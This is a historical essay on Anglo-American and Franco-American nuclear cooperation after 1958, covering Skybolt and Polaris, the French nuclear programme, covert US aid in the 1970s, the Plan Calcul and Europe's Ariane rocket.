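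The *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1959) covers classified information for defence plans, training, intelligence on enemy weapons, delivery systems and military reactors. Each government would also share information on weapons when it judged this necessary to improve the other's ability to design and make them. The United States would allow the sale of one complete submarine propulsion plant and supply enriched uranium to fuel it for ten years. The Royal Navy put the reactor into HMS *Dreadnought*, its first nuclear-powered submarine.

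Britain accepted restrictions in return. It could use what it received only for defence plans "in the mutual interests of the two countries". It also could not pass American secrets or equipment to a third country without permission, unless the United States had already given that country the same information. This later limited what Britain could offer France. The treaty also forbade the transfer of complete atomic weapons in either direction. The United States placed nuclear bombs at RAF bases under a separate arrangement called Project E, but kept custody of them in peacetime.

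The scientists met in Washington at the end of August. The Americans described nine of their weapon designs and the British seven, including devices from the Grapple Z test series, then under way. Macmillan wrote in his diary that the Americans had expected the exchange to be "all give" but found that Britain was ahead in some respects. He had reason to want to believe this, but the US Atomic Energy Commission also told Congress that some British advances would benefit the United States. John Corner, a leading British weapons theorist, estimated that the British gained two years of knowledge.

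An amendment signed in May 1959 extended cooperation beyond information. According to Hansard's *Atomic energy anglo american agreement*, Macmillan told Parliament that Britain could now buy components of atomic weapons "other than the actual warheads" and that the two countries could exchange nuclear materials. Between 1960 and 1979 Britain sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium and received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases a bomb's yield. Much of the uranium became submarine fuel.

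Britain also adopted the American W28 warhead and built its own version, called Red Snow. The W28 was lighter than Green Grass, the large British fission warhead then in service, and needed much less fissile material. A bomb with Red Snow cost £500,000, compared with £1.2 million for its predecessor. Red Snow, rather than the designs Britain had tested at great expense in the Pacific, became the RAF's first true hydrogen bomb.

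### Why Washington relented

British capability, Sputnik, and the executive branch's long-standing wish to cooperate are competing explanations for why American cooperation resumed. Eisenhower's support was not enough by itself, because he had wanted to cooperate since 1953 and the Joint Committee had still defeated him in 1956. But it meant the administration was ready to act when Congress became more open to persuasion.

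The timing suggests that Sputnik influenced the American decision more than Britain's hydrogen bomb did. Eisenhower and Dulles decided to seek a new law 18 days after Sputnik's launch. Britain's first successful hydrogen bomb test, Grapple X, came 17 days later, so it cannot have caused their decision. The earlier Grapple tests may have contributed, since Britain already appeared to have the bomb and few outsiders knew how poorly the two-stage designs had performed. But in the five years before Sputnik, British bombs had won only modest concessions, and a British official in 1956 could reasonably have concluded that building a bomb had failed as a bargaining move.

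British capability mattered more once the bill reached Congress. By the time members voted, Britain had exploded bombs of 1.8 and 3 megatons. Its poor record on spies also seemed less important now that the Soviet Union was apparently ahead anyway. Eisenhower wanted the freedom to help all of NATO, and he might have got it if the shock of Sputnik had been enough by itself, but Congress gave weapons designs only to the ally that could already make the weapons. Sputnik therefore best explains why the ban ended in 1958, and Britain's bombs explain why it ended for Britain but not for Canada or West Germany.

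### Skybolt and the Nassau meeting

Britain soon gave up part of its independence to save money. Blue Streak, the ballistic missile it was developing, was expensive and vulnerable to a Soviet first strike. At Camp David in March 1960 Eisenhower promised Macmillan a replacement called Skybolt, and Macmillan's government cancelled Blue Streak the next month. Bombers would launch Skybolt about 1,000 miles from its target, so the RAF's ageing fleet could remain useful without getting through Soviet air defences. The Americans would pay to develop it and Britain would pay only for the missiles it bought. Macmillan also let American submarines use a base at Holy Loch in Scotland, under an understanding loosely connected to the Skybolt promise.

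Skybolt kept failing its tests and its costs rose. Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, decided in late 1962 to cancel it. The United States had better missiles in its silos and submarines, but Britain had nothing to replace Skybolt. Many in London suspected that the cancellation was meant to end the British deterrent, especially since McNamara had publicly criticised small national nuclear forces that June.

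Kennedy later asked the political scientist Richard Neustadt to investigate the Skybolt affair, and Neustadt found more confusion than ill intent. McNamara had warned his British counterpart, Peter Thorneycroft, in November and waited for him to propose a substitute, while Thorneycroft waited for the Americans to offer one. Neustadt's explanation is plausible because McNamara had sound military reasons to cancel the missile. If it is right, an ally could nearly lose its main weapon without anyone in Washington having decided to take it away.

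Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau in the Bahamas from 18 to 21 December 1962. Kennedy offered to share the cost of finishing Skybolt or to supply Hound Dog, another air-launched missile. Macmillan wanted Polaris, which American submarines carried, and warned that his government might fall if he went home without it. Some State Department officials objected that the sale would offend other European allies and make it harder to create a shared NATO nuclear force. Kennedy agreed to the sale within three days.

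Kennedy offered Britain Polaris missiles without warheads. Britain would build the submarines and warheads itself and would assign the force to NATO, except when the British government decided that "supreme national interests are at stake". Both leaders could present the result as a success, since Kennedy had placed the British force within the alliance and Macmillan had kept the right to use it alone. Kennedy made France a similar offer, which de Gaulle refused.

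The earlier British programme made this settlement much easier. Kennedy did not need Congress to permit the transfer of nuclear weapons, because Britain could make its own warheads. The 1958 agreement also excluded a separable means of delivery from its definition of an atomic weapon, so a missile without a warhead did not count as one. The two governments signed the Polaris Sales Agreement on 6 April 1963, and Britain paid a 5% surcharge on the missiles towards their development costs. The first British Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1968.

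### How independent the British force has been

Britain's deterrent is independent in the sense that the prime minister can order a launch without American permission. The submarines and their crews are British, and Britain assembles and maintains its own warheads.

Britain relied on American help to build and maintain its nuclear force. It tested its bombs underground in Nevada from 1962 until October 1992, when President George H. W. Bush halted both American and British testing there. In the early 1970s, Britain feared that Soviet missile defences around Moscow could stop Polaris. Sonnenfeldt (1971) told Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, in *NSSM 123* that Britain had asked for help with an upgrade called Super Antelope. The project became Chevaline, which Britain ran itself at a cost of about £1 billion and did not deploy until 1982.

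Records published by the National Security Archive (2021), a research group in Washington, show that British officials in the 1970s and 1980s wanted modern missiles partly because they were unsure whether they could rely on the United States in future, and partly to stay ahead of the French. They still chose to buy from the United States, which suggests that they feared being abandoned in a war more than losing their supplies. According to the Archive, American officials understood that Britain wanted to be able to strike the Soviet Union if Washington did not come to its aid. The Americans expected something in return, and President Nixon suggested that the British could "block for us" in the European Community.

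Britain replaced Polaris with another American missile, Trident, in the 1990s. It draws its missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy at Kings Bay in Georgia, where the Americans service them. The warhead appears to resemble an American design, the W76, and British government auditors found that most spending on developing and producing it took place in the United States. In 2014 a cross-party British commission on Trident estimated that the force would probably last months rather than years if the United States withdrew all cooperation.

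### The agreement since 2024

Under its 1958 text, the Mutual Defence Agreement as a whole stays in force until both governments agree to end it, although people often describe it as a treaty that had to be renewed every ten years. Only the permission to transfer materials and weapon parts had an expiry date. In *Message to the Congress of the United States from President Bush*, Bush (2004) asked Congress to extend that permission to the end of 2014, and the two governments extended it again in 2014. The 2014 version, published as the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (2014), still opens by noting that both countries have made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons.

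A further amendment took effect on 14 November 2024 and removed the expiry date, so Britain no longer needs an extension every ten years. This does not guarantee steady cooperation. *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) points to archival evidence that cooperation rose and fell over the decades even though the treaty remained in force. Under Article I of the 1958 text, each government shares only what it judges will promote its own defence without unreasonable risk, so Washington could withhold a particular design or material without ending the agreement.

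## France builds an independent nuclear force

Unlike Britain, which could complain after 1946 that the United States had broken a wartime agreement to share nuclear technology, France had never been offered one. A few French scientists worked with the British in Montreal during the war, and one of them, the chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt, learned how to separate plutonium from spent uranium. But the Quebec Agreement barred Britain and the United States from sharing atomic information with a third country without each other's consent, and the McMahon Act then shut France out along with every other country.

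Charles de Gaulle, who led the provisional government, created an atomic energy commission, the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), in October 1945. Its first scientific head, the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a communist who opposed weapons work, and the government dismissed him in 1950. In 1952 parliament approved a five-year plan for plutonium-producing reactors at Marcoule, in the Rhône valley. The stated purpose was energy, but the plutonium could also be used in bombs, and the deputies rejected a communist amendment that would have banned that use.

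### From the CEA to the hydrogen bomb

Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France met ministers, officers and scientists on 26 December 1954 to discuss whether France should make nuclear weapons. At the end he favoured starting secret work on a bomb and a nuclear submarine. *Les Défis de la Dimension Européenne*, an essay on French deterrence, treats this as the launch of the weapons programme. But participants later disagreed about whether he had decided anything, and his government fell six weeks after the meeting. Officials acted as though he had decided to go ahead, and within days of the meeting the CEA had set up a weapons office under the bland name Bureau of General Studies. According to the same essay, many of the first leaders of the CEA's military arm had been in the wartime Resistance and were used to secret work.

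The next prime minister, Edgar Faure, said publicly that France would not build nuclear weapons, while his ministers arranged secret funds for the research. Guy Mollet, who took office in January 1956, was also reluctant at first and interested in a European atomic community that might have renounced nuclear weapons. During the Suez crisis in November 1956, the Soviet Union hinted at rocket attacks on Britain and France, and the United States made Britain abandon the invasion of Egypt instead of supporting its allies. By the end of the month, Mollet's government had signed an agreement between the defence ministry and the CEA to prepare for a nuclear test. In Britain, Macmillan responded to the same humiliation by repairing relations with Washington.

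Félix Gaillard, the last of these prime ministers to take a major decision on the bomb, ordered preparations for a test in early 1960. The order is dated 11 April 1958, four days before parliament brought down his government. When de Gaulle returned to power in June, he inherited a programme with a plutonium supply, a test site in the Sahara and a test date. He confirmed the date and ended a recent agreement to work on nuclear weapons with West Germany and Italy. He also increased the programme's funding, justified it publicly, and made sure that no later government could quietly drop it.

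France exploded its first bomb near Reggane, in the Algerian Sahara, on 13 February 1960. At about 65 kilotons, it was more than twice as powerful as Britain's first. The test cannot have surprised Washington, because three months earlier the CIA had finished a secret report on French plutonium production and weapons work. The Russian International Affairs Council's *The CIA Declassified Reports on The French Nuclear Weapons Program (1959)* describes that report.

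France tested its first bomb a little over five years after Mendès France's meeting, slightly faster than Britain had after its decision of January 1947. It tested a hydrogen bomb on 24 August 1968, eight and a half years after its first bomb, whereas Britain had needed five years and China less than three. French weapons scientists later recalled that in 1967 a British counterpart, William Cook, had confirmed which of their competing designs was right. If they were correct, this last step also depended on foreign help.

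France fielded its nuclear force in stages, starting with Mirage IV bombers, which entered service with atomic bombs in 1964. The first land-based missiles and the first missile submarine followed in 1971.

### What Washington refused and what it supplied

France asked for American help well before its first nuclear test. A French request was on the agenda when Dulles met Selwyn Lloyd, the British foreign secretary, in Bermuda in March 1957, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, a collection of declassified documents with commentary. Eisenhower was willing to share weapons technology with France, but the law prevented him and Dulles wanted to go slowly. The 1958 amendment to that law allowed help only for allies that had made "substantial progress", and France, still two years from a test, did not qualify. After the test, some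 American officials proposed loosening the law to help France, but others opposed the change.

Opposition to helping France hardened under Kennedy. Some Pentagon officials wanted to help, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk strongly resisted. According to the Wilson Center, senior officials feared that a French force might start an arms race in Western Europe, encourage West Germany to want its own bomb, or even trigger a nuclear war. They were also quarrelling with de Gaulle about how to run the Western alliance. American officials had excluded Britain in 1946 mainly to protect secrets, but now they were more concerned about the spread of nuclear weapons and control over an ally.

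The United States refused France more than weapons information. It sold Britain a submarine reactor but would not sell one to France. In 1958 and 1959 it also refused to transfer an inertial guidance system, which steers a missile by measuring the missile's movement, according to a chronology in Inria's *Séminaire supercalculateurs* (2013). On 1 August 1963 Kennedy made any American assistance conditional on French nuclear policy complying with the McMahon Act and on France integrating its force into NATO.

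President Johnson's administration made this a written rule in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (NSAM 294, 1964). The memorandum opposed new national nuclear forces unless their owners assigned them to NATO, followed NATO's targeting plans and reserved independent use for moments "when supreme national interests were at stake". Britain had accepted these terms at Nassau. So the United States objected to a second European nuclear power only if it would choose its own targets.

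In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant*, written in late 1964, Rusk explained that the rule barred anything that would significantly help France acquire an independent strategic force or would make the United States look like a major supplier to one. He wrote that officials should take equal care not to deny France ordinary cooperation.

France asked to buy 63 kilograms of uranium-235. In a 1959 agreement, the United States had promised to supply enriched uranium for the land-based prototype of a submarine reactor, though France had to design the reactor itself. Rusk recommended approving the request. He accepted the US Atomic Energy Commission's view that the uranium mattered little to the French programme, and thought that a refusal would look like breaking a firm commitment. The British had also been able to cite an American promise in 1946, but the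 promise to France was part of an agreement made under American law, and Rusk wanted to honour it.

The most useful equipment the United States supplied was a dozen tanker aircraft, which France ordered in 1962. The Mirage IV could not fly deep into the Soviet Union and back without refuelling in the air, and France had no tanker of its own. The first version of the independent deterrent therefore depended on American aircraft, which arrived in the same year that the United States adopted NSAM 294, its policy against helping the French nuclear force. A document published by The Black Vault (1964) shows that American officials made another exception within weeks of NSAM 294 by letting the sale of an advanced jet engine to France continue, although they knew it would improve French nuclear capability.

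These sales suggest the policy was less strict in practice than in its text, though they gave France less help than Britain received. Buying aircraft and fuel saved France time, but it still had to develop its own warheads, missiles, guidance and submarine reactors.

### Why de Gaulle turned down Polaris

After the Nassau meeting in December 1962, Kennedy offered France Polaris missiles on the same written terms as Britain. The offer could have ended most of France's independent effort, since Polaris was the best missile of its kind and France was years from having one. De Gaulle rejected it at a press conference on 14 January 1963. He began with the practical objection that France had neither submarines to launch the missiles nor thermonuclear warheads to put on them. Britain had warheads and was entitled to American help with both, so the same terms were worth far less to France.

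American diplomats hinted that they could discuss the warhead problem, but de Gaulle also objected to placing French weapons in a NATO force under American command. The clause on supreme national interests did not reassure him, because he doubted that a government could pull its submarines out of an integrated command and communications system during a crisis. Macmillan had accepted nearly identical wording, so the two leaders differed mainly in how far they trusted the United States in such a crisis.

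In August 1963 the under secretary of state, George Ball, wrote to Kennedy about "a further nuclear offer" to de Gaulle, in a memorandum that the Wilson Center lists, but no agreement followed. In 1966 de Gaulle withdrew France from NATO's military structure, which made it certain that France would not meet the condition in NSAM 294.

### Computers and the Plan Calcul

Designers of hydrogen bombs need large computers to simulate how a weapon behaves in the instant before it flies apart. In 1964 two American companies, Control Data and IBM, announced new machines far faster than anything made in France, and the CEA wanted them. Rusk was already considering two computer cases when he wrote about the uranium. He found them harder to decide because no government agreement covered the sales, and he was unsure whether blocking them would slow the French enough to justify interfering with trade.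 According to Inria's chronology, the US government refused an export licence in May 1965.

Shortly before the refusal, in 1964, the American company General Electric had taken control of Bull, the leading French computer maker, which had run out of money. French ministers could now see that a foreign government could withhold the best machines and that France no longer had a strong company that might build replacements. On 19 July 1966, a small council of ministers responded by settling on the Plan Calcul, a programme to create a French computer industry. Its main instrument was a new company, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII), formed by merging two smaller firms.

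The embargo made the plan politically easy to defend, but the plan did not provide a substitute for the embargoed computers. According to Inria, CII was to make mid-range computers for business, while its plans for a very large machine, the P4, remained vague. The largest computer CII built, the Iris 80, was roughly comparable to a mid-range IBM model from the mid-1960s. The weapons designers would have needed something much faster.

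In October 1966, three months after the council's decision, the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the American treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, agreed a compromise under which the civil side of the CEA could buy large American computers but the weapons division could not. The CEA received a Control Data 6600 a year later and a large IBM machine in 1968. *Staying with IBM, Shunning National Champions* describes how the CEA insisted on the most powerful scientific computers available, whoever made them. The CEA's needs had helped to justify a French computer industry, but it was unwilling to buy its most powerful computers from that industry.

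The Plan Calcul, which France began in 1966 to escape dependence on American computer makers, failed as an industrial project. The historical article *Plan Calcul* (2022), which draws on the programme's archives, finds that the government wanted to avoid running computing like a state arsenal but ended up as the funder, entrepreneur and client of CII, the national champion. In the 1974–75 session, a French Sénat committee described CII's finances as very difficult despite good technical and commercial results. Its members hoped that Unidata, a partnership with Philips of the Netherlands and Siemens of Germany, would lead to a full merger. The government instead abandoned Unidata in 1975 and merged CII with Honeywell-Bull, a company under American control.

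France still tested its hydrogen bomb in 1968, three years after the refusal and long before the Plan Calcul could have supplied a suitable computer. The weapons division still had several less advanced American computers, which it could combine. The refusal of one critical input delayed the weapon somewhat and, separately, gave ministers a reason to spend public money on an industry that could not compete with IBM.

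### What the force cost

The nuclear force took roughly a quarter of French defence spending in the later 1960s. At its peak, around 1967, it took close to half of the equipment budget and about 1% of GDP. Britain's first bomb cost under 0.2% of GDP a year, but that figure covers only the bomb and the factories needed to make it, while the French figure includes bombers, missiles and submarines. To help fund the force, the French army and navy kept using older conventional equipment.

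The enrichment plant at Pierrelatte, also in the Rhône valley, was the largest single project. It made highly enriched uranium by pumping uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, which let the lighter atoms through slightly faster. In 1955 France had considered buying such a plant with British help, but Britain withdrew after Washington objected. The plant eventually cost about 5 billion francs, roughly a quarter of France's average annual defence spending between 1960 and 1967. This was several times the first estimate, and the overrun provoked a motion of censure in parliament in 1962.

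The enrichment plant at Pierrelatte is also the clearest example of a burden that American refusal imposed. The United States had enormous enrichment plants and sold uranium from them for civil reactors on condition that buyers did not use it for weapons. After 1959, Britain could exchange its plutonium for American enriched uranium. France wanted the same material for hydrogen bombs but had to build its own plant, which did not deliver highly enriched uranium until 1967.

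### Did exclusion cause the French programme?

The dates are less useful here than in the British case because the McMahon Act was already in force when France made each of its decisions. One test is whether France would have accepted American weapons if it could have had them. In the late 1950s Washington was willing to station nuclear weapons in France under American custody. According to an editorial note by the Office of the Historian, it also told its embassy in Paris to negotiate an agreement that would help French NATO forces train with such weapons. De Gaulle would not allow American warheads on French soil unless France controlled them, and he later refused Polaris. The American offers did not stop the French programme. No American president offered warheads under full French control, so nobody can say whether that would have stopped it.

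Doubt about American protection explains more of the French programme. Mendès France held his meeting seven months after France lost the battle of Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, where Eisenhower had declined to rescue the French garrison with air strikes. After Sputnik, French strategists could also argue that an American president would hesitate to defend Paris if Soviet missiles could destroy New York in return. The best known of these strategists was Pierre Gallois, a retired air force general. In 1964, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *De Gaulle's Force de Dissuasion* called him the force's chief architect. The article argued that the force was a considered answer to French strategic needs, and that American readers were wrong to dismiss it as one old man's vanity. But Gallois's theory better explains why de Gaulle expanded the programme than why it began, because the Marcoule reactors and the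 weapons office both came before Soviet missiles could reach American cities.

Suez has a similar limitation as an explanation, because the weapons office was already nearly two years old by November 1956. But the crisis changed the minds of Mollet and other politicians who might have stopped the work, which mattered a great deal because French governments often lasted less than a year.

National standing was a motive for the French bomb from the beginning. Britain had tested its bomb in 1952, and in October 1954 the Western allies agreed to rearm West Germany on condition that it did not make nuclear weapons on its own territory. Without a bomb, France would share West Germany's position rather than Britain's. Mendès France could already make this argument in December 1954, when the arguments about Soviet missiles were not yet available.

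Pressure from within the CEA is the hardest explanation to dismiss. Five prime ministers held office between the 1954 meeting and Gaillard's order, and their public positions ranged from enthusiasm to denial. Pierre Guillaumat, the engineer who ran the CEA from 1951, and a small group of officers and scientists kept building whatever a bomb would need, so each new government found the work further advanced. Roitto saw the same pattern among British officials in 1945 and 1946, but the French officials had more freedom to act because their ministers changed so often. French uranium probably made the bomb possible without prompting the decision. A March 1964 overview, summarised in Nonproarchive's *French Nuclear Weapons Program* (2023), gives the discovery of large deposits in France as the reason for the turn to weapons in 1954, but French geologists had found an important deposit as early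 as 1948.

The CEA's preparations and France's wish for international standing therefore best explain how the programme began, while Suez and doubt about American protection best explain why politicians then committed themselves to it. American refusal delayed the force and made it much more expensive, but did not start the programme. The refusal also made de Gaulle's case for self-reliance easier to argue, particularly after July 1958, when Washington gave Britain nuclear assistance that it refused France.

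### Covert American help in the 1970s

For almost thirty years the French and American governments let the public believe that France had built its nuclear force alone. In 1989 the political scientist Richard Ullman reported in *Foreign Policy* that the United States had been secretly helping the French nuclear programme since 1973. His article, "The Covert French Connection", was based on interviews with more than 100 former officials. Documents released since then confirm most of his account but show that he dated the start too late, as the National Security Archive's *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* also notes. Nixon made the basic decision to help in February 1970.

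Nixon admired de Gaulle and wanted better relations with France. In late 1969 the French armaments ministry asked the Pentagon for advice on missile reliability, re-entry vehicles (the casings that protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere) and navigation by the stars. Packard (1970), in *Deputy Secretary of Defense Packard to Kissinger*, set out the obstacles. The main one was NSAM 294, a presidential policy that a president could set aside without asking Congress. When de Gaulle's successor, Georges Pompidou, visited Washington in February 1970, Nixon decided to be "forthcoming".

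American help began in March 1971, when Nixon approved what Kissinger called "minimal aid", which would improve France's existing missiles but not develop new ones. French engineers sent summaries of their technical problems, and Americans replied with advice on matters such as propulsion and electrical connectors. The French said the advice saved them "time and money". Nixon refused help with star navigation because his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, thought it would make French missiles accurate enough to attack Soviet weapons. Talks on nuclear safety followed in June 1972, and Americans were allowed to explain the principle of the electronic locks on their bombs but not the details.

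In 1973 the French defence minister, Robert Galley, came secretly to the United States to ask for much more help, with multiple warheads, underground testing and the trigger of a French hydrogen bomb. He knew the effects of earlier refusals because he had worked at the CEA and run the Plan Calcul. American law still forbade officials to give him weapon designs, so he and Kissinger discussed "negative guidance". French scientists would describe what they were considering, and Americans would tell them when an approach was wrong. Kissinger believed that this did not require the consent of Congress.

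Whether the Americans ever gave such guidance on warheads is uncertain. Ullman's sources said they did. But the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze* (1975) records American officials telling a French visitor in November 1975 that the Atomic Energy Act prevented them from helping with the trigger. Ullman thought cooperation was most intense after 1977, under President Carter, and few documents from those years are public. His interviewees also admitted that nobody really knew what American and French scientists told each other in informal conversation.

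Kissinger wanted to strengthen the West against the Soviet Union, but he also feared that the European Community would become a rival bloc and thought he could use French hopes of nuclear help to divide it. He told colleagues that he wanted to make Galley "drool" while giving him very little. One memorandum to Kissinger, in the Wilson Center's digital archive, pointed out that the proposed programme would create "a degree of French dependence" and let Washington control the advice that followed. When the two governments quarrelled over the Arab-Israeli war that October, the new requests made no progress for more than a year, although the older help continued.

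In 1975, *Memorandum From President Ford to Secretary of Defense Schlesinger* authorised help with the M-4, France's next submarine missile. Americans could advise on releasing several warheads at one target but not on aiming each warhead separately. Ford and Kissinger still intended to go slowly and, as Kissinger put it in the American record of a conversation that year, "to get something for it".

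The Pentagon had meanwhile accepted samples of French re-entry materials without permission to test them. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt recommended exposing the samples to an underground nuclear explosion in Nevada and not telling the French. They thought an enthusiastic Pentagon official would probably pass on the result anyway. Kissinger initialled his approval and wrote "See me" beside it.

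The question of selling computers to France arose again when France ordered a Control Data 7600 for its weapons division, after Kissinger had promised sympathetic consideration. IBM protested because American officials had told it that such sales were forbidden. Kissinger asked for an exception in May 1976 in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*. He argued that a refusal would insult the French and slow their nuclear work somewhat but would not prevent it. Ford told the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, that there was a problem with IBM to sort out, "but I have made the decision", according to the American memorandum of their meeting.

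Both governments played down the relationship when Ullman revealed it. The White House said the cooperation was lawful, rested on a 1961 agreement, had resumed in 1972 and had expanded in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. The 1972 date fits the safety talks but leaves out the missile advice, which began in 1971. France confirmed the help but said its forces did not depend on "foreign technologies", the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) reported.

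France regained American help even though it never put its nuclear force under NATO, as Kennedy and Johnson had required. French capability made this possible, because refusing help could no longer prevent a French bomb. But that had been true since 1960, and three presidents still refused for most of the decade. Help resumed only when a president thought the French force useful and a French leader wanted to talk. Similarly, Britain's bombs had done little to restore American help until Sputnik changed opinion in Washington.

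The United States also readmitted France on much narrower terms than Britain. France had no treaty on weapon design and received no American missiles, and Kissinger could slow the advice whenever the two countries fell out. He wanted secrecy partly because other allies might have asked for the same help. But France had less to lose than Britain if the help stopped, because it already built its own missiles, submarines and warheads. Kissinger estimated that France would have continued without the Americans, but more slowly.

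## Europe builds the Ariane rocket

American worries about French missiles extended to civilian rockets, because a rocket that can launch a satellite can, with some changes, carry a warhead. But with communications satellites, Washington's main concern was commercial. By the early 1970s European companies could build these satellites, but Europe had no rocket able to take one to geostationary orbit, 36,000 km above the equator, where a satellite stays above the same spot on Earth. The United States had launched European scientific satellites cheaply or for free, but it was much less willing to launch satellites that might compete with an American-led network.

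### The failure of Europa

Europe's first attempt at a large launcher grew out of Blue Streak, a missile that Britain cancelled in 1960. According to The Space Review, Rolls-Royce obtained an American rocket engine, copied it and then developed its own version for the missile. Britain offered Blue Streak to its neighbours as the first stage of a civilian rocket, Europa, and France and West Germany built the upper stages. The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) ran the project from 1964.

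ELDO had little control over the companies doing the work, because each government insisted on placing contracts with its own industry. *A History of the European Space Agency* (Krige and Russo, 2000) describes the resulting failure of the improved Europa II. On 5 November 1971 the rocket flew normally for 130 seconds before its guidance computer failed, and it broke up soon afterwards. Investigators found that the wiring in the third stage obeyed "none of the elementary rules" for keeping signals and power apart. The computer was a prototype from a fighter aircraft programme that had since stopped using it. In April 1973 France and West Germany agreed to stop Europa II, when the next rocket was already on its way to the launch site in French Guiana.

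Britain had lost interest years earlier. At a ministerial meeting in November 1970, the British representative said Europe could expect "a reasonable American response" whenever it needed a launcher, and declined to help pay for a larger successor, Europa III.

### Intelsat and the American terms

American policy on communications satellites centred on Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run a single worldwide network. Members voted in proportion to their investment. Comsat, an American company, managed the network and began with 61% of the votes, while the European members together had 30%. By the early 1970s Americans supplied 52% of Intelsat's capital, but Intelsat spent 92% of its money in the United States.

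Washington had both commercial and diplomatic reasons for promoting Intelsat. Grosselin, writing in the *Space Force Journal*, argues that American presidents put cooperation with many countries, especially newly independent ones, ahead of short-term profit. A separate European network threatened both aims because it could take traffic from Intelsat and encourage other regions to leave.

*National Security Action Memorandum No. 338*, which President Johnson's national security adviser sent to the relevant departments in September 1965, set out Johnson's policy on foreign communications satellites (Bundy, 1965). The United States would not give help that significantly encouraged other countries to develop their own systems. Countries that received American technology or launches had to promise in writing to use them within Intelsat's rules.

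Two years later Bundy's successor, Rostow (1967), circulated a somewhat looser version, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)*. Under it, the government "may decline" to help if a country would use the technology in a way inconsistent with a single global system. The same limits applied to experimental and operational launches. Officials could also investigate a satellite's real purpose instead of accepting the applicant's account.

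In 1966 the Johnson administration offered ELDO American rocket hardware and technical advice, partly because officials hoped that civilian rockets would draw French money and engineers away from nuclear missiles. But a European launcher would also let Europeans launch satellites that competed with Intelsat, and the administration never settled whether protecting Intelsat mattered more than slowing French missile work.

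Symphonie, a pair of communications satellites that France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to build, tested the policy. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* says the two countries first designed the satellites to compete with Intelsat. In 1968 the project's directors asked NASA to launch them. NASA replied that October that it would launch them for a fee if both sides agreed that the satellites were experimental, and that any later operational use would have to comply with Intelsat's rules. The directors took this as a refusal to launch anything commercial and decided to use Europa II instead.

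From 1969 the question of launches became tied to NASA's invitation for Europe to help develop the next generation of American spacecraft, including the reusable Space Shuttle. If Europe paid at least 10% of the Shuttle's development costs, then estimated at $10 billion over ten years, the United States would sell it launches for any peaceful purpose consistent with international agreements. That share would have cost Europe about as much as developing a European launcher.

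The value of this promise depended on how many Intelsat votes a launch needed. In October 1970 the State Department said it would launch a European satellite unless Intelsat objected, which the Europeans understood to require a two-thirds majority against them. Intelsat's assembly had 77 members, so 26 friendly votes would have been enough to prevent an objection. In February 1971 the department said that two-thirds, or 52 members, had to vote in favour. Comsat and the American aerospace industry had pressed for the tougher line. Clay Whitehead, who ran telecommunications policy in the White House, complained that the Shuttle deal would give away American know-how "at 10 cents on the dollar".

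That September Washington dropped the link between launches and the Shuttle but kept the two-thirds rule. It also objected to the area Europe wanted its satellites to cover, which stretched into North Africa and the Middle East. American officials knew exceptions for other countries would weaken their position. In a declassified memorandum held by the National Archives, one official worried about a planned launch for Canada. If the French thought the Canadian system was independent of Intelsat, he wrote, there would be "no way to deny them launch assistance" for a European one.

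After Europa II failed, Symphonie's owners had to go back to NASA. In September 1972 NASA repeated that it would launch a purely experimental satellite unconditionally, but that a satellite with any commercial future would need American support or a two-thirds vote in Intelsat. French and German negotiators went to Washington early in 1973 but could not persuade the Americans to change their position, and the German negotiator wrote "Es ist schwer!" ("It's hard!") on the document that set out the terms.

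### The bargain of July 1973

In September 1972 the French space agency, CNES, proposed a cheaper rocket called LIIIS, later renamed Ariane. Its engineers avoided designs that needed technical breakthroughs. They took the first stage from the plans for Europa III and based the second stage on the first, with one engine of the same type. They added a small liquid-hydrogen third stage, whose engine was already well advanced. CNES put the development cost at 1.7 billion francs, compared with more than 3 billion for Europa III.

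France could not easily afford even this rocket alone, and it needed other countries' satellites to provide enough launches. In December 1972 it offered to pay most of the cost and bear the development risks if its partners contributed 40%. CNES would run the project and a French company would lead the construction, to avoid the divided management that had ruined Europa.

West Germany had once been one of the strongest supporters of a European launcher, but it now preferred to build Spacelab, a laboratory that would fly inside the American Shuttle. Britain wanted Marots, a satellite for communicating with ships. France, West Germany and Britain traded support for one another's projects. By mid-July 1973 France had offered 10% of the cost of Spacelab, and West Germany about 18.5% of the cost of the rocket. Britain then offered £4 million, or 1.8%, on condition that British companies supplied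 the guidance system and France helped to pay for Marots.

The Belgian minister Charles Hanin, who chaired the talks, spent two weeks flying between capitals to seek more funding. According to Space Daily's *Thirty five years of Ariane*, 27% of the rocket's funding had been pledged on the eve of the final meeting, presumably not counting France's share. Hanin talked privately with the ministers of each delegation in turn, and on 31 July ten countries accepted the package. France eventually paid a little over 60% of the cost and West Germany about a fifth. Member states received contracts roughly in proportion to what they paid, which made the arrangement easier to defend at home but limited the freedom to choose the cheapest supplier.

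The draft agreement put the rocket's cost at 2.47 billion francs, including a margin for overruns. That was roughly 0.2% of one year's French GDP, shared among several countries over several years, so the rocket cost France far less than its nuclear force did. The 1973 package also became the basis for the European Space Agency (ESA), which took over the programme in 1975.

Europe continued to seek both independence and partnership with the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *Ambitious New Programs Planned* reported in 1985 that ministers had agreed to spend $2.6 billion on a module for the planned American space station, while France pressed for more independence in space.

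### Did Washington refuse?

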